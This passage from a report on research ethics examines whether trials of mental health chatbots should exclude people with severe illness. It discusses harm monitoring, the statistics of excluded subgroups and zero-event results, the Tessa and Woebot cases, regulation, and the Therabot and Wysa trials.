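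Researchers also can't count on participants to report harm themselves. Hall and colleagues think participants in online studies are unlikely to do so even when they have a way to. They cite a review of 23 trials of digital treatments, in which 69% had published some information about how they would identify adverse events but only 26% reported how many there were. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events.

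Much of this, though, is neglect rather than inability. The app trials were more likely to report adverse events if their participants had schizophrenia or if the app tracked symptoms. Teams evidently look harder for harm when they expect it. Hall and colleagues also cite a review that found that trials reduced risk mainly by excluding high-risk people. A team that does this may conclude that it doesn't need to look for harm, although some of its participants will later become suicidal.

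A remote team can phone participants who give worrying answers, as the team in the body dysmorphic disorder trial did. In the Dutch trial, a psychologist phoned participants whose suicidal thoughts or depression rose above the entry cutoffs after they joined, and the team contacted the family doctor of anyone it couldn't reach. The team therefore had a way to respond to the same level of risk for which it turned people away. If half the sample started above the cutoffs, a trial might need more staff to make these calls.

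Chatbot researchers can also use the time and text of every message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes risk as building up over days or weeks, often with compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people. Software could detect that a participant with bipolar disorder has started writing for hours at 4 a.m., which a search for only the word "suicide" would miss. This pattern might appear before his answers to a weekly questionnaire change.

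Closer monitoring reduces participants' privacy, and Arnautovska and Milton (2025) note in *The era of digital mental health interventions* that suicide prevention apps have to balance the two. An Australian trial in the review by Bailey and colleagues let people with suicidal thoughts take part without giving contact details. If someone at high risk didn't call a crisis service within two days, the service could call them only if they had left a number. Requiring a number would have let the service call everyone in that situation, but it would probably have driven away some people who had come because the program was anonymous.

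Even careful monitoring will miss some crises. A person can go from a passing thought of death to an attempt within hours, and neither a weekly questionnaire nor a monthly clinic visit will catch that. A trial can't promise to rescue anyone, and participants should know this before they join. An Australian school program told students that a psychologist checked its website only once a day, on weekdays.

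Researchers must also decide which changes to treat as harm. Therapy can make people feel worse for a while, for example when someone with a phobia first faces what they fear. Arnautovska and Milton discuss a study in which 20 research experts agreed on ten safety recommendations for digital treatments. The experts did not regard a short-term decline as a safety concern in itself, but wanted researchers to monitor it and follow people up after treatment. In the review of app trials, 6.7% of participants in 13 app groups deteriorated. Some of them would have deteriorated without an app, so researchers need a control group to estimate how much of the deterioration the apps caused.

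Whether researchers can respond in time therefore depends on how they design the trial. They can't in an anonymous, fully automated trial that loses most of its participants, but they are much better able to if they have participants' phone numbers, ask them questions regularly and keep a clinician on duty. A team could change the design instead of excluding the patients.

### No trials, no use and no unsupervised use

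People who worry about chatbots and severe illness may want to keep patients out of trials, stop them from using chatbots at all, or stop them from using chatbots without supervision. Writers often cite the same evidence for all three positions, but each needs different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Does it allow a supervised trial? |
|---|---|---|
| No enrollment in trials | The chatbot may harm patients (3), and the team cannot respond in time (4) even with better safeguards | No |
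| No use at all | The harm (3) outweighs any benefit, even under supervision and for people with no other care | No |
| No unsupervised use | Patients need care (1) that a chatbot can't supply (2) or may come to harm (3), and supervision reduces the danger | Yes |

Whether excluding patients from a trial is justified depends on how well the research team can catch and treat harm. If the team could catch and treat most of it, the possibility of harm would not justify exclusion, since drug trials also enroll patients despite possible harm. Patients' need for professional care is a reason to exclude them only if the trial would take that care away.

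A ban on all use needs far more evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 people on a waiting list would get markedly worse over three months. If a chatbot prevented this in six of them but caused it in three others who would have been fine, 17 would get worse instead of 20, so the group would be better off with the chatbot despite the harm to those three. To justify a ban, researchers would have to show that chatbots make more people worse than they protect, and nobody has measured this.

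The evidence best supports a rule against unsupervised use of generative chatbots by people with psychosis or mania. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a 2026 letter in which Keshavan and colleagues support generative AI for people with serious mental illness, or at risk of psychosis, only as an addition to care, with a clinician supervising and a route to urgent help.

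That position supports supervised trials, because nobody can know whether supervision makes a chatbot safe for people with psychosis until some of them have used one under supervision. Concern about marketing is also a reason to run trials. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require at least two well-designed randomized trials of any AI psychotherapy chatbot before it goes on sale. The FDA had not approved any such chatbot by early February 2026. Neither position is a reason to exclude patients from a supervised trial.

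### Protection, fair selection and choice

Three principles of research ethics bear on whether to enroll someone in a study. Protection requires researchers to keep risks as low as they can and to accept only those that the expected benefits justify. Fair selection requires them to choose participants for scientific reasons, so that no group bears too much of the risk or misses out on the benefits because it is inconvenient to study. Respect for choice requires them to let adults who understand a study decide for themselves whether to join.

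For the accountant, these principles hardly conflict. He is well, he can understand the consent form, and his risk in a 12-week trial is small if someone watches for signs of mania. Excluding him overrides his choice and makes him little safer. For a woman in the middle of a manic episode, protection should come first because she can't weigh the risks at that point.

A person's choice to join a study carries less weight if they misunderstand what they are choosing. Diel and colleagues describe therapeutic misconception, in which a chatbot's warm manner leads users to overestimate how much it can help. A lonely, severely depressed man may agree to a trial because he thinks he is getting a therapist. The researchers can correct this by telling him what the chatbot can't do, and that nobody knows how often such chatbots make people worse. If he still wants to join, they should respect his decision.

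Hall and colleagues argue that what counts as fair selection changes as research progresses. They consider it ethical to restrict the sample in a first test of whether a treatment is safe and seems to work, but think larger trials before a wide release should include the kinds of people who will use the product, with all their other conditions. On this view, a team may exclude people with bipolar disorder from a first pilot but needs a better reason to exclude them from the last trial before launch.

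Patients have had little say in who is excluded. Arnautovska and Milton criticize the panel of 20 experts for lacking people with experience of mental illness, who might accept more or less risk than a researcher would accept on their behalf.

### The case for reconsidering exclusion

McCall, Hadjistavropoulos and Loutzenhiser (2021) argued that researchers should reconsider their exclusion criteria in trials of digital mental health treatment. Most of the evidence on this question comes from internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, where severe depression has been less of an obstacle than many researchers expected.

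Exclusion can also hurt people. In the Big White Wall trial, the website automatically turned away applicants with more severe depression, and some of them complained by email, disappointed, frustrated and feeling shut out. A person who already feels worthless may take being told they are too ill for a self-help study as confirmation. It is unknown how often this does lasting damage, but a safety argument is incomplete if it includes only the risks of taking part.

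*New consensus guidelines offer a roadmap for digital mental health services* reports on guidelines whose authors object that excluding suicidal patients withholds support when they may need it most. *Do Nonsuicidal Severely Depressed Individuals with Diabetes Profit from Internet-Based Guided Self-Help?* states that no scientific evidence supports any specific exclusion criteria in online treatment. But its authors think it may be reasonable to exclude people at acute risk of suicide or in a psychotic episode, and their own trial excluded people with a potential risk of acute suicidal thoughts.

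Those who favor caution can reasonably reply that the reassuring evidence may not carry over to generative chatbots, because it comes from online courses with fixed content, some of them with a human guide. A good average result can also hide serious harm to one or two people. Wrongly enrolling someone is worse than wrongly excluding them, because the excluded person loses a treatment that may not work, while the enrolled person may die in a study that the researchers designed. In the waiting list example, the benefit to six people would not make up for the harm to three, because the researchers would be responsible for that harm.

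The safety argument justifies excluding people who are acutely psychotic, manic or planning suicide from any trial of a generative chatbot that they would use alone at home. It is much weaker for someone who is stable and in treatment, whose clinician can read the conversations and stop them. It is also weaker for people who already use ChatGPT every night, since a monitored trial may be safer than their current use. A cautious team could start with stable patients who have a clinician, compare their adverse events with those of a control group, and admit people at higher risk only if the chatbot group does no worse.

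## When the people tested are not the people who use the chatbot

A research team that excludes the accountant with bipolar disorder protects him from its chatbot during the trial. When the company later releases the chatbot, he can download it like anyone else, and nobody knows whether it is safe for people like him. Fang and colleagues therefore argue that exclusion "shifts rather than resolves uncertainty". If he uses the chatbot, he does so alone at home, without a consent form, a weekly questionnaire or a clinician who might phone.

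### Products that reach people their trials left out

Fang's team find this especially troubling in self-care tools, because designers promote them for use without a clinician. People who can't get other care have the most reason to rely on these tools, and researchers know least about how safe the tools are for those who are severely ill. Only seven of the 91 papers in the team's review presented tools designed mainly to address safety, privacy or trust.

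The team also object that excluding anyone in therapy treats seeking help as evidence of illness, although a person in therapy may be coping better than someone who has avoided it. They cite an estimate that half of all people will have a mental disorder at some point in life. A rule against any past disorder would therefore exclude much of the general population, which many of these tools are meant for.

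Excluding people from a study shifts risk onto them only if they can later get the product. If a doctoral student tests a prototype on ten healthy volunteers and never releases it, no one else will use it. The best evidence that excluded people do get such products comes from digital treatments other than chatbots.

Taher, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 23 studies of internet programs, phone apps and virtual reality treatments. Researchers limited risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups, and eight of the studies collected no safety data. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023) found similar exclusions in another set of digital trials, 13 of which left out people with more serious and enduring illness.

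Taher's team then checked which of the treatments were on the market and found six. All six had information on who should and should not use them, but people in the groups that researchers had excluded could often use them. Only two gave users data on adverse events, and the team found no information on whether any developer still monitored risk. Like Hall and colleagues, Taher's team accept exclusion in early tests of a treatment but not after researchers have established basic safety. They recommend testing treatments in high-risk groups with appropriate safeguards.

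Two of the trials in their review show what a narrower sample could have missed. EMPOWER is an app that helps people with schizophrenia watch for early signs of relapse. Of the 42 people in the group that used it, 11 had adverse events related to the app. Two said it had made them more paranoid, and one said its questions had brought back traumatic memories of psychosis. A pilot on healthy volunteers could not have revealed the memory problem, because they have no memories of psychosis.

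The other trial, of 3,755 university students, tested Sleepio, an online course for insomnia and one of the six products on the market. The trial's paper reported no adverse events, but Taher's team point out that the treatment led to a sustained increase in mania. The researchers could detect this because they had measured mania in a very large sample.

### How an average can hide a group

The average effect of a chatbot depends on who uses it. If its users fall into separate groups, the average effect on all of them is

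E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₖeₖ

where e₁ is the average effect in the first group, s₁ is that group's share of all users, and the shares add up to 1. A group that makes up a small share of users has little influence on the total, even if the effect on its members is large.

Suppose a depression chatbot has a million users, 95% with mild symptoms and 5% with severe ones. It lowers PHQ-9 scores by an average of two points in the mild group and raises them by four points in the severe group, compared with having no chatbot.

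| Group | Share of users | Average effect | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 0.95 | 2 points better | +1.9 |
| Severe symptoms | 0.05 | 4 points worse | −0.2 |
| All users | 1.00 | 1.7 points better | +1.7 |

A trial that excluded the severe group would find an average improvement of 2.0 points, close to the true average of 1.7. But it would not show that the 50,000 people in that group would be four points worse off on average.

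The result for the mild group doesn't show how the chatbot affects people with severe symptoms. If x is that unknown effect, the formula becomes E = 1.9 + 0.05x. The overall improvement is 1.4 points if x is −10 and 2.4 points if x is +10. The trial's data fit both values equally well, because nobody in the trial had severe symptoms.

Researchers can still make an educated guess by assuming that x is close to 2. The evidence on severe depression makes that assumption reasonable for online courses in cognitive behavioral therapy. It is much harder to defend when someone with delusions uses a generative chatbot, because agreement that comforts a worried student could strengthen a delusion.

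The people excluded from a trial may also benefit more than those tested. Feng and colleagues found that chatbots reduced distress more in subclinical and clinical samples than in nonclinical ones. If people with severe symptoms improved by six points, the true average improvement would be 2.2 points, and the trial would have underestimated the chatbot's benefit.

A trial open to everyone would still include too few people with severe symptoms to estimate x precisely. Among 200 typical users, about ten would have severe symptoms, with perhaps five in each group. If changes in their scores had a standard deviation of five points, the margin of error for x would be about six points either way, and an apparent harm of four points could easily be due to chance. With 100 severely ill people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. Researchers who want to know x therefore have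 to recruit these people deliberately and report their results separately.

The formula also works for rates of serious harm. Suppose the chatbot causes a crisis in one of every 10,000 users with mild symptoms and one of every 100 with severe symptoms. Among a million users, 5% of them with severe symptoms, there would be 95 crises in the mild group and 500 in the severe group. A trial that excluded the severe group would be studying a risk of 1 in 10,000. The risk among all users would be about 6 in 10,000, and 84% of the crises would happen to people the trial left out.

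The share of users with severe symptoms can also change, for example if a psychiatric clinic recommends the chatbot. If that share reached a third, the two effects in the table would cancel out exactly. Above a third, the average user would be worse off, even though the software and its effect on each group had not changed.

### Zero events among 81 people

*Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial in which 160 American adults were assigned to a generative or a rule-based version of the chatbot Woebot. The researchers, all from the company that made Woebot, recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the chatbot in either group. These results are only limited evidence that the chatbot is safe.

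The generative version had 81 users. Suppose each had the same unknown chance, p, of a serious adverse event during the two weeks. The chance that one person has no event is 1 − p. If one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance that all 81 have none is (1 − p)⁸¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives 81 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/81, or 3.7%. The shortcut is known as the rule of three: if none of n people had an event, the upper bound is about 3/n. (Without the approximation, the answer here is 3.6%.)

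The result is compatible with any risk below 3.7%, and some of those risks would be alarming in a widely used product. Among a million users, a 3.7% risk would mean 37,000 people having an event every two weeks. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants without an event to lower the upper bound to 1 in 1,000.

Even this loose bound applies only to people like those in the trial who use the same software for the same length of time. The researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts accompanied by a plan or intent, and anyone who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. For those people n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any p, so the data are consistent with any risk from 0% to 100%.

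In other ways the entry rules were fairly open. They did not mention diagnoses, treatment or severe symptoms, so a man with bipolar disorder could have joined. But the paper does not report how many participants had a severe condition. If there were five such people in the generative group, the absence of events among them would put the upper bound for people like them at 45%. (The shortcut is too rough for such a small n.)

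The chatbot's design also limits what the trial can show about suicidal users. Software checked every typed message for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a mention of recent harm. If it flagged a message, the user saw an offer of helplines and the language model never received the text. In the generative group, 61 of the 81 users never triggered this detector, so up to 20 did, even though the team had screened out people with a suicide plan or intent. Some of the alerts were probably false alarms. Withholding flagged messages from the model was a sensible precaution, but the trial therefore did not test how the model would have answered them.

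After the trial, the team checked all 2,207 generated replies against rules such as not giving medical advice. They found no violations, but one reply still bothered them. A user had written only that they felt hungover, and Woebot replied that drinking too much can mean having a good time and making memories. Most people would see this as a clumsy attempt at warmth, but it might sound like encouragement to a woman who has just relapsed after three weeks without alcohol. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who reads it, and in a small sample with few people in recovery, such a reply is unlikely to harm anyone.

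### Who uses chatbots

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of those who had done so had not told anyone. The figures come from a nationally representative survey that McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) conducted in November 2025. Many of these young people would have been too young for the Woebot trial, which admitted only adults.

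HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,500 American adults, a quarter of whom used AI for information on physical or mental health. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 27% said they used it because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not pay for one. More than half used it before or after seeing a doctor.

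Neither set of figures separates people with a psychiatric diagnosis from everyone else, so they don't provide the shares used in the formula. A 19-year-old who is nervous about an exam and one who hears voices would both count as users.

Company data come closer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed certain signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table applies the 2025 rates to a billion users. Those rates may have changed, so the column is only a guess at the current numbers.

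| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, 2025 | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The counts also include false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. Suppose 500 of every million users are psychotic or manic, and the software detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 300 people. The software then flags 700 people, or 0.07% of users, but only 57% of them are psychotic or manic, and it misses another 100 people who are.

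The figures probably understate severe mental illness among users because they count signs that appear in one week's conversations, not diagnoses. The accountant could ask ChatGPT about tax law every day without ever showing signs of his bipolar disorder. The figures would also miss a woman with schizophrenia who is well that week, though she might be at risk later.

Still, the figures help explain why small trials seldom observe these problems. In a random sample of 81 weekly ChatGPT users, there is about a 94% chance that nobody would show signs of psychosis or mania that week. A mental health chatbot may attract more people in difficulty, but researchers can't assume that a small trial will include them by chance.

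Some of the people at risk would also pass a screen based on past diagnoses. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases were in people having their first episode. Before that episode, they could truthfully have reported no past diagnosis of psychosis. The 61% is a share of cases, so it doesn't by itself show that first episodes carry a higher risk. To judge that, we would also need to know what share of the center's other patients with psychosis were having their first episode.

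Other people know they are in danger but have not told anyone who could act on it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her case does not show what effect the chatbot had. Most trials would have excluded her if she had answered their questions honestly, but she would have been eligible under a rule that relied on what her therapist knew.

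### Tessa, in the trial and on the website

Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 because of its dieting advice, shows how much a chatbot's use can differ from its testing. It began as a rule-based program that taught young women to question harmful ideas about weight and appearance. In a randomized trial published in 2022, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues assigned 700 women aged 18 to 30 to Tessa or a waitlist. All were at high risk of an eating disorder, but the researchers had excluded anyone who appeared to have one already. Over the next six months, worries about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group.

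This design was sensible for a program meant to prevent eating disorders. The association then offered Tessa on its website, where people look for help because they or someone close to them may already be ill. In 2023 the association announced that it would close its telephone helpline, which left visitors with fewer ways to reach a person. It withdrew Tessa that May, after an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder published the advice the chatbot had given her.

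Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had also added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. The women in the trial had received messages that the researchers had written or approved in advance, but visitors to the website could now get replies that no clinician had read.

The new software probably mattered more than the exclusion of patients. The original Tessa might have been of little use to someone with anorexia, but it could not write a diet plan. The new version could have given the same advice to the women in the trial, and that advice would have been bad for them too. Including patients in 2022 would not have revealed the fault, because the trial tested the original version.

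The difference in users made the fault more dangerous. Advice to eat 500 fewer calories a day is ordinary on a fitness website, but it can be harmful to a woman who is starving herself. In the formula, both the effect on each group and the groups' shares had changed, and the trial had not measured the new values. The count in the rule of three also goes back to zero when developers change the software in a way that could affect safety. Woebot's generative version ran on OpenAI models that were already old when the paper came out, so the results from its 81 users are weak evidence about a chatbot built on a current model.

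### Labels and terms of use

The labels Taher's team found vary a good deal, which matters because a developer might reply that the label tells patients not to use the product. Actissist, an app for psychosis, was for use only under the supervision of a qualified professional. Three of the six products carried a statement that they were not for emergencies, with details of where to get urgent help. Only two specified a minimum age.

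General-purpose chatbots tend to have broader disclaimers. Anthropic warns that its chatbot, Claude, cannot replace professional mental health care and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The warning describes what the product is for, but a woman with bipolar disorder can't learn from it whether she can safely talk to Claude about her divorce.

A warning works only if people read it, see that it applies to them and have somewhere else to go. Someone having a first psychotic episode usually doesn't think he is ill, and someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever. A stable patient with bipolar disorder is more likely to obey the warning, because he knows his diagnosis and is thinking clearly. Warnings may therefore deter stable patients but not the ones at greatest risk.

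Suppose 100 people with bipolar disorder want to use a chatbot, and ten of them are manic. If half of the 90 stable people obey the warning label but only one of the manic people does, 45 stable people and nine manic people remain. The label keeps 46 people away, but the proportion who are manic rises from 10% of the original group to nearly 17% of those who remain.

Fang and colleagues also object that self-care technology can leave users with both the risk of harm and the blame for it. If the accountant ignores a warning and becomes ill, the developer can point to the terms he accepted. The team suggest that developers say when a tool is appropriate, because a person's needs and ability to look after themselves change over time. An instruction such as "Stop using this app and call your doctor if you have slept under four hours for three nights" would be more useful to him than a ban on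 everyone with his diagnosis.

Safety features inside the product have similar weaknesses if users must set them up. In 2026 OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that connects people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. But the feature is hard to find, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026), and may be difficult for a person in crisis to set up. It would work better for people who turned it on while they were well.

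### What the law covers

American law regulates chatbots more by what companies sell them for than by who uses them. The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore needs the agency's permission, while one that sells a companion for everyday stress can often avoid review. The agency's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, but the agency had not approved any by early February 2026.

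Under FDA rules, Woebot's generative version was an investigational device, so nobody could legally use it outside an approved trial, even though it had a detector for dangerous messages and strict limits on what the model could write. During the two-week trial, anyone the researchers had turned away could still use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot with looser controls.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law forbids companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

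The act may stop companies from selling an untested chatbot as a therapist, which would protect people who might otherwise mistake it for one. But it does not distinguish between mild and severe illness, and it does not punish people for what they type into a chatbot, so a man in Chicago who is becoming manic can still talk to ChatGPT all night. The act also restricts the arrangement that looks safest for severely ill patients, in which a clinician supervises a chatbot that talks to them.

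A ban on patients using chatbots would be very hard to enforce. Companies do not know their users' diagnoses. To find out, they would have to collect medical records from hundreds of millions of people or trust what users tell them. Many people would lie or switch to another chatbot, and some would avoid getting a diagnosis.

Developers can instead change how a chatbot responds when a conversation shows signs of danger. OpenAI did this in October 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and retrained ChatGPT's default model to avoid affirming delusions. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common in challenging conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. In its own tests on difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%.

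These are large improvements, and they could help people whom no trial would have enrolled. But they came after hundreds of millions of people had started using ChatGPT, including many with the conditions that researchers exclude for safety. Taher and colleagues recommend using safety data from the research phase to decide how to protect users after release, but researchers can't collect that data on people they exclude. OpenAI also graded only ChatGPT's replies and did not measure what happened to the people who read them.

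## Trials in people with clinical depression and anxiety, and the safeguards they used

A few research teams have enrolled people with clinical levels of depression or anxiety and relied partly on close monitoring to keep them safe. This is still uncommon in studies of generative chatbots. The review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* found 20 studies of generative chatbots that offered support or therapy. Sixteen targeted the general population, and the review lists only one with psychiatric outpatients.

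### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a purpose-built generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. It is unrelated to Terabot, the Polish program for inpatients with schizophrenia. The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019. The version in the trial ran on two open language models from 2023, which the team trained further on expert-curated therapy dialogues.

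Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, they recruited 210 American adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. They assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

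The trial targeted three conditions. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, reports that 142 participants had major depression, 116 had generalized anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. These numbers add up to 347, so at least 69 of the 210 participants were in more than one of these groups.

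Accounts of the trial differ on how ill the participants were. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes them as having diagnosed conditions, including eating disorders. The National Elf Service describes them as having clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, which a questionnaire can detect without a diagnosis, or being only at high risk of an eating disorder. The second description is more cautious and fits the trial's name for its third group, "clinically high risk".

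*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, reports that Heinz's team still excluded the people who worry researchers most, those with suicidal ideation, severe depression, mania or psychosis. But the trial did admit people in treatment. About 27% of participants were receiving some, and 17 people had both medication and psychotherapy. Noa could have joined this trial, although her antidepressant would have kept her out of the Kai trial.

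The table shows how much more the Therabot group improved than the waitlist group. The anxiety and weight-concern results are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

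Effects of about 0.8 are large by the usual rule of thumb, but the intervals are wide enough to include small effects. Dartmouth's headline figure, an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, is less informative because it leaves out the waitlist group. In the first four weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waitlist group. By week eight, the waitlist group had improved by 4.2 points, more than half of the Therabot group's 7.9.

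Participants knew whether they had access to Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference may reflect hope or disappointment. About 60% had a university degree, and everyone had responded to an advert for a study of an AI chatbot. But only seven people left the trial in eight weeks, so dropout can't explain much of the result. In the Therabot group, 95% used the chatbot at least once, and users sent an average of 260 messages each.

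### What the Therabot staff had to do

The team had two safeguards in place while participants used Therabot. Software screened messages for language that suggested a crisis, and staff read the chatbot's replies. Staff read the replies only after they had been sent, so a participant could see bad advice before anyone on the team did. If a reply was inappropriate, someone contacted the participant to correct it.

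Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice. Screening at entry is not enough, because some participants expressed suicidal ideation even though the researchers had excluded people with it.

Staff corrected 13 of Therabot's replies. If 106 people sent an average of 260 messages each, they sent about 27,500 in all, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100. But if each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that needed correcting. Nobody knows what would have happened after these 13 replies if staff had not been reading the conversations, and the good results were for Therabot with staff supervision.

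### Later studies of Therabot

Dartmouth has since begun testing Therabot in a group that many chatbot trials exclude. Clinical Trials Finder's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression* lists a trial of a version called Therabot-CALM for 15 people with cannabis use disorder plus anxiety, depression or both. The trial started in April 2025, and the registry lists it as recruiting.

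According to Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, another entry for the same trial, researchers interview participants and adjust Therabot-CALM in response. After a second interview, participants use the chatbot at least once a day for four weeks. They then answer questionnaires on its usability and on their cannabis use, depression and anxiety, and return for a last interview. The trial has 15 participants and no control group, so it can show whether they will use the chatbot, but not whether it works.

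Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported that further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start in July 2026. Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company to eventually bring Therabot into use. In August, Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist* (2026) reported that Therabot was available only in approved research studies. Two unrelated products had the same name, so a patient who had read about the trial could easily end up using the wrong chatbot.

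### The Wysa trial on an NHS waiting list

The 2025 Therabot trial recruited through adverts. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) instead recruited patients from a National Health Service (NHS) waiting list for talking therapy in London. They tested a version of the chatbot Wysa that used AI to interpret messages but drew on a predetermined library of content, so it was not fully generative.

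The researchers assigned two patients to Wysa for every one in the control group and followed everyone for 12 weeks. All patients kept their usual care. With an uneven split, more people get the chatbot and researchers learn more about how they use it, but the comparison is less precise than an even split of the same sample would give.

The entry rules were strict for a trial in a clinical service. Patients had to have mild to moderate problems and score 15 or lower on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. Meinert's team excluded people with suicidal ideation, past or current major mental illness, psychotic symptoms in the past six months, a personality disorder or a neurodevelopmental condition. They also excluded anyone who had been under specialist mental health services in the past two years or had already tried talking therapy without success.

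These rules made recruitment very difficult. The services received about 800 referrals a month, but only about 100 of those patients met the criteria. Recruitment lasted four and a half months, so enrolling every eligible patient would have given the trial about 450 people, fewer than the 480 it needed. Many patients also started therapy quickly and became ineligible. The team screened 2,161 patients, randomized 76 and had final results for 46.

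Meinert and colleagues considered removing the score cutoffs to recruit more people, but kept them because removing them could have shifted the trial toward moderate and severe symptoms and increased the risk to patients. That was a reasonable decision for a team without extra staff. But a trial too small to answer its question also has an ethical problem, because participants take on some risk and effort while researchers learn very little.

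Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups. After adjusting for starting scores, the Wysa group finished 0.3 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, so the result is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or meaningful harm. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points with Wysa and 3.7 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

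Other features of the trial would have made a benefit hard to see:

- On average, patients in both groups had nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the 12 weeks, although the trial had recruited them as people waiting for therapy.
- Of the 30 people in the Wysa group's final sample, 12 never used the app.
- Seven of those 30, but none of the 16 in the control group, belonged to service categories for severe or very severe nonpsychotic problems.

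The last of these imbalances also shows that the score cutoffs did not keep out everyone whom clinicians regarded as severely ill.

The team found no adverse events in patients' clinical records, but the records would include only problems patients had reported to the service or a crisis team. Four users asked for urgent help through the app, and its software flagged suicidal language from a fifth. A person reviewed each alert, and the users received details of suitable services. Like the Therabot trial, this one had excluded people with suicidal ideation, but suicidal language appeared in both.

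### A chatbot between therapy sessions

Limbic Care was an early example of a language-model tool used under clinical supervision. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which patients in NHS group therapy used it between sessions for eight to ten weeks to work through exercises their clinicians had assigned. The tool combined GPT-4 with separate software that assessed the user's emotional state and helped keep the conversation safe. Clinicians monitored the conversations for harmful replies.

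Testing a chatbot with patients who already have a therapist deals with several objections to enrolling them. The chatbot has a limited task, and a clinician who sees a worrying message knows the person who wrote it. The researchers compared Limbic Care with a workbook but did not assign patients at random. If the more motivated patients chose the app, they might have attended more sessions and improved more whichever tool they used.

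ExpandXR gives clinicians even more control. First responders with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) wear a headset that places AI characters in the room with them, so they can practice facing situations they fear. A therapist watches throughout and can make the scene less intense or stop it. The main drawback is that every hour with the AI requires an hour of a therapist's time.

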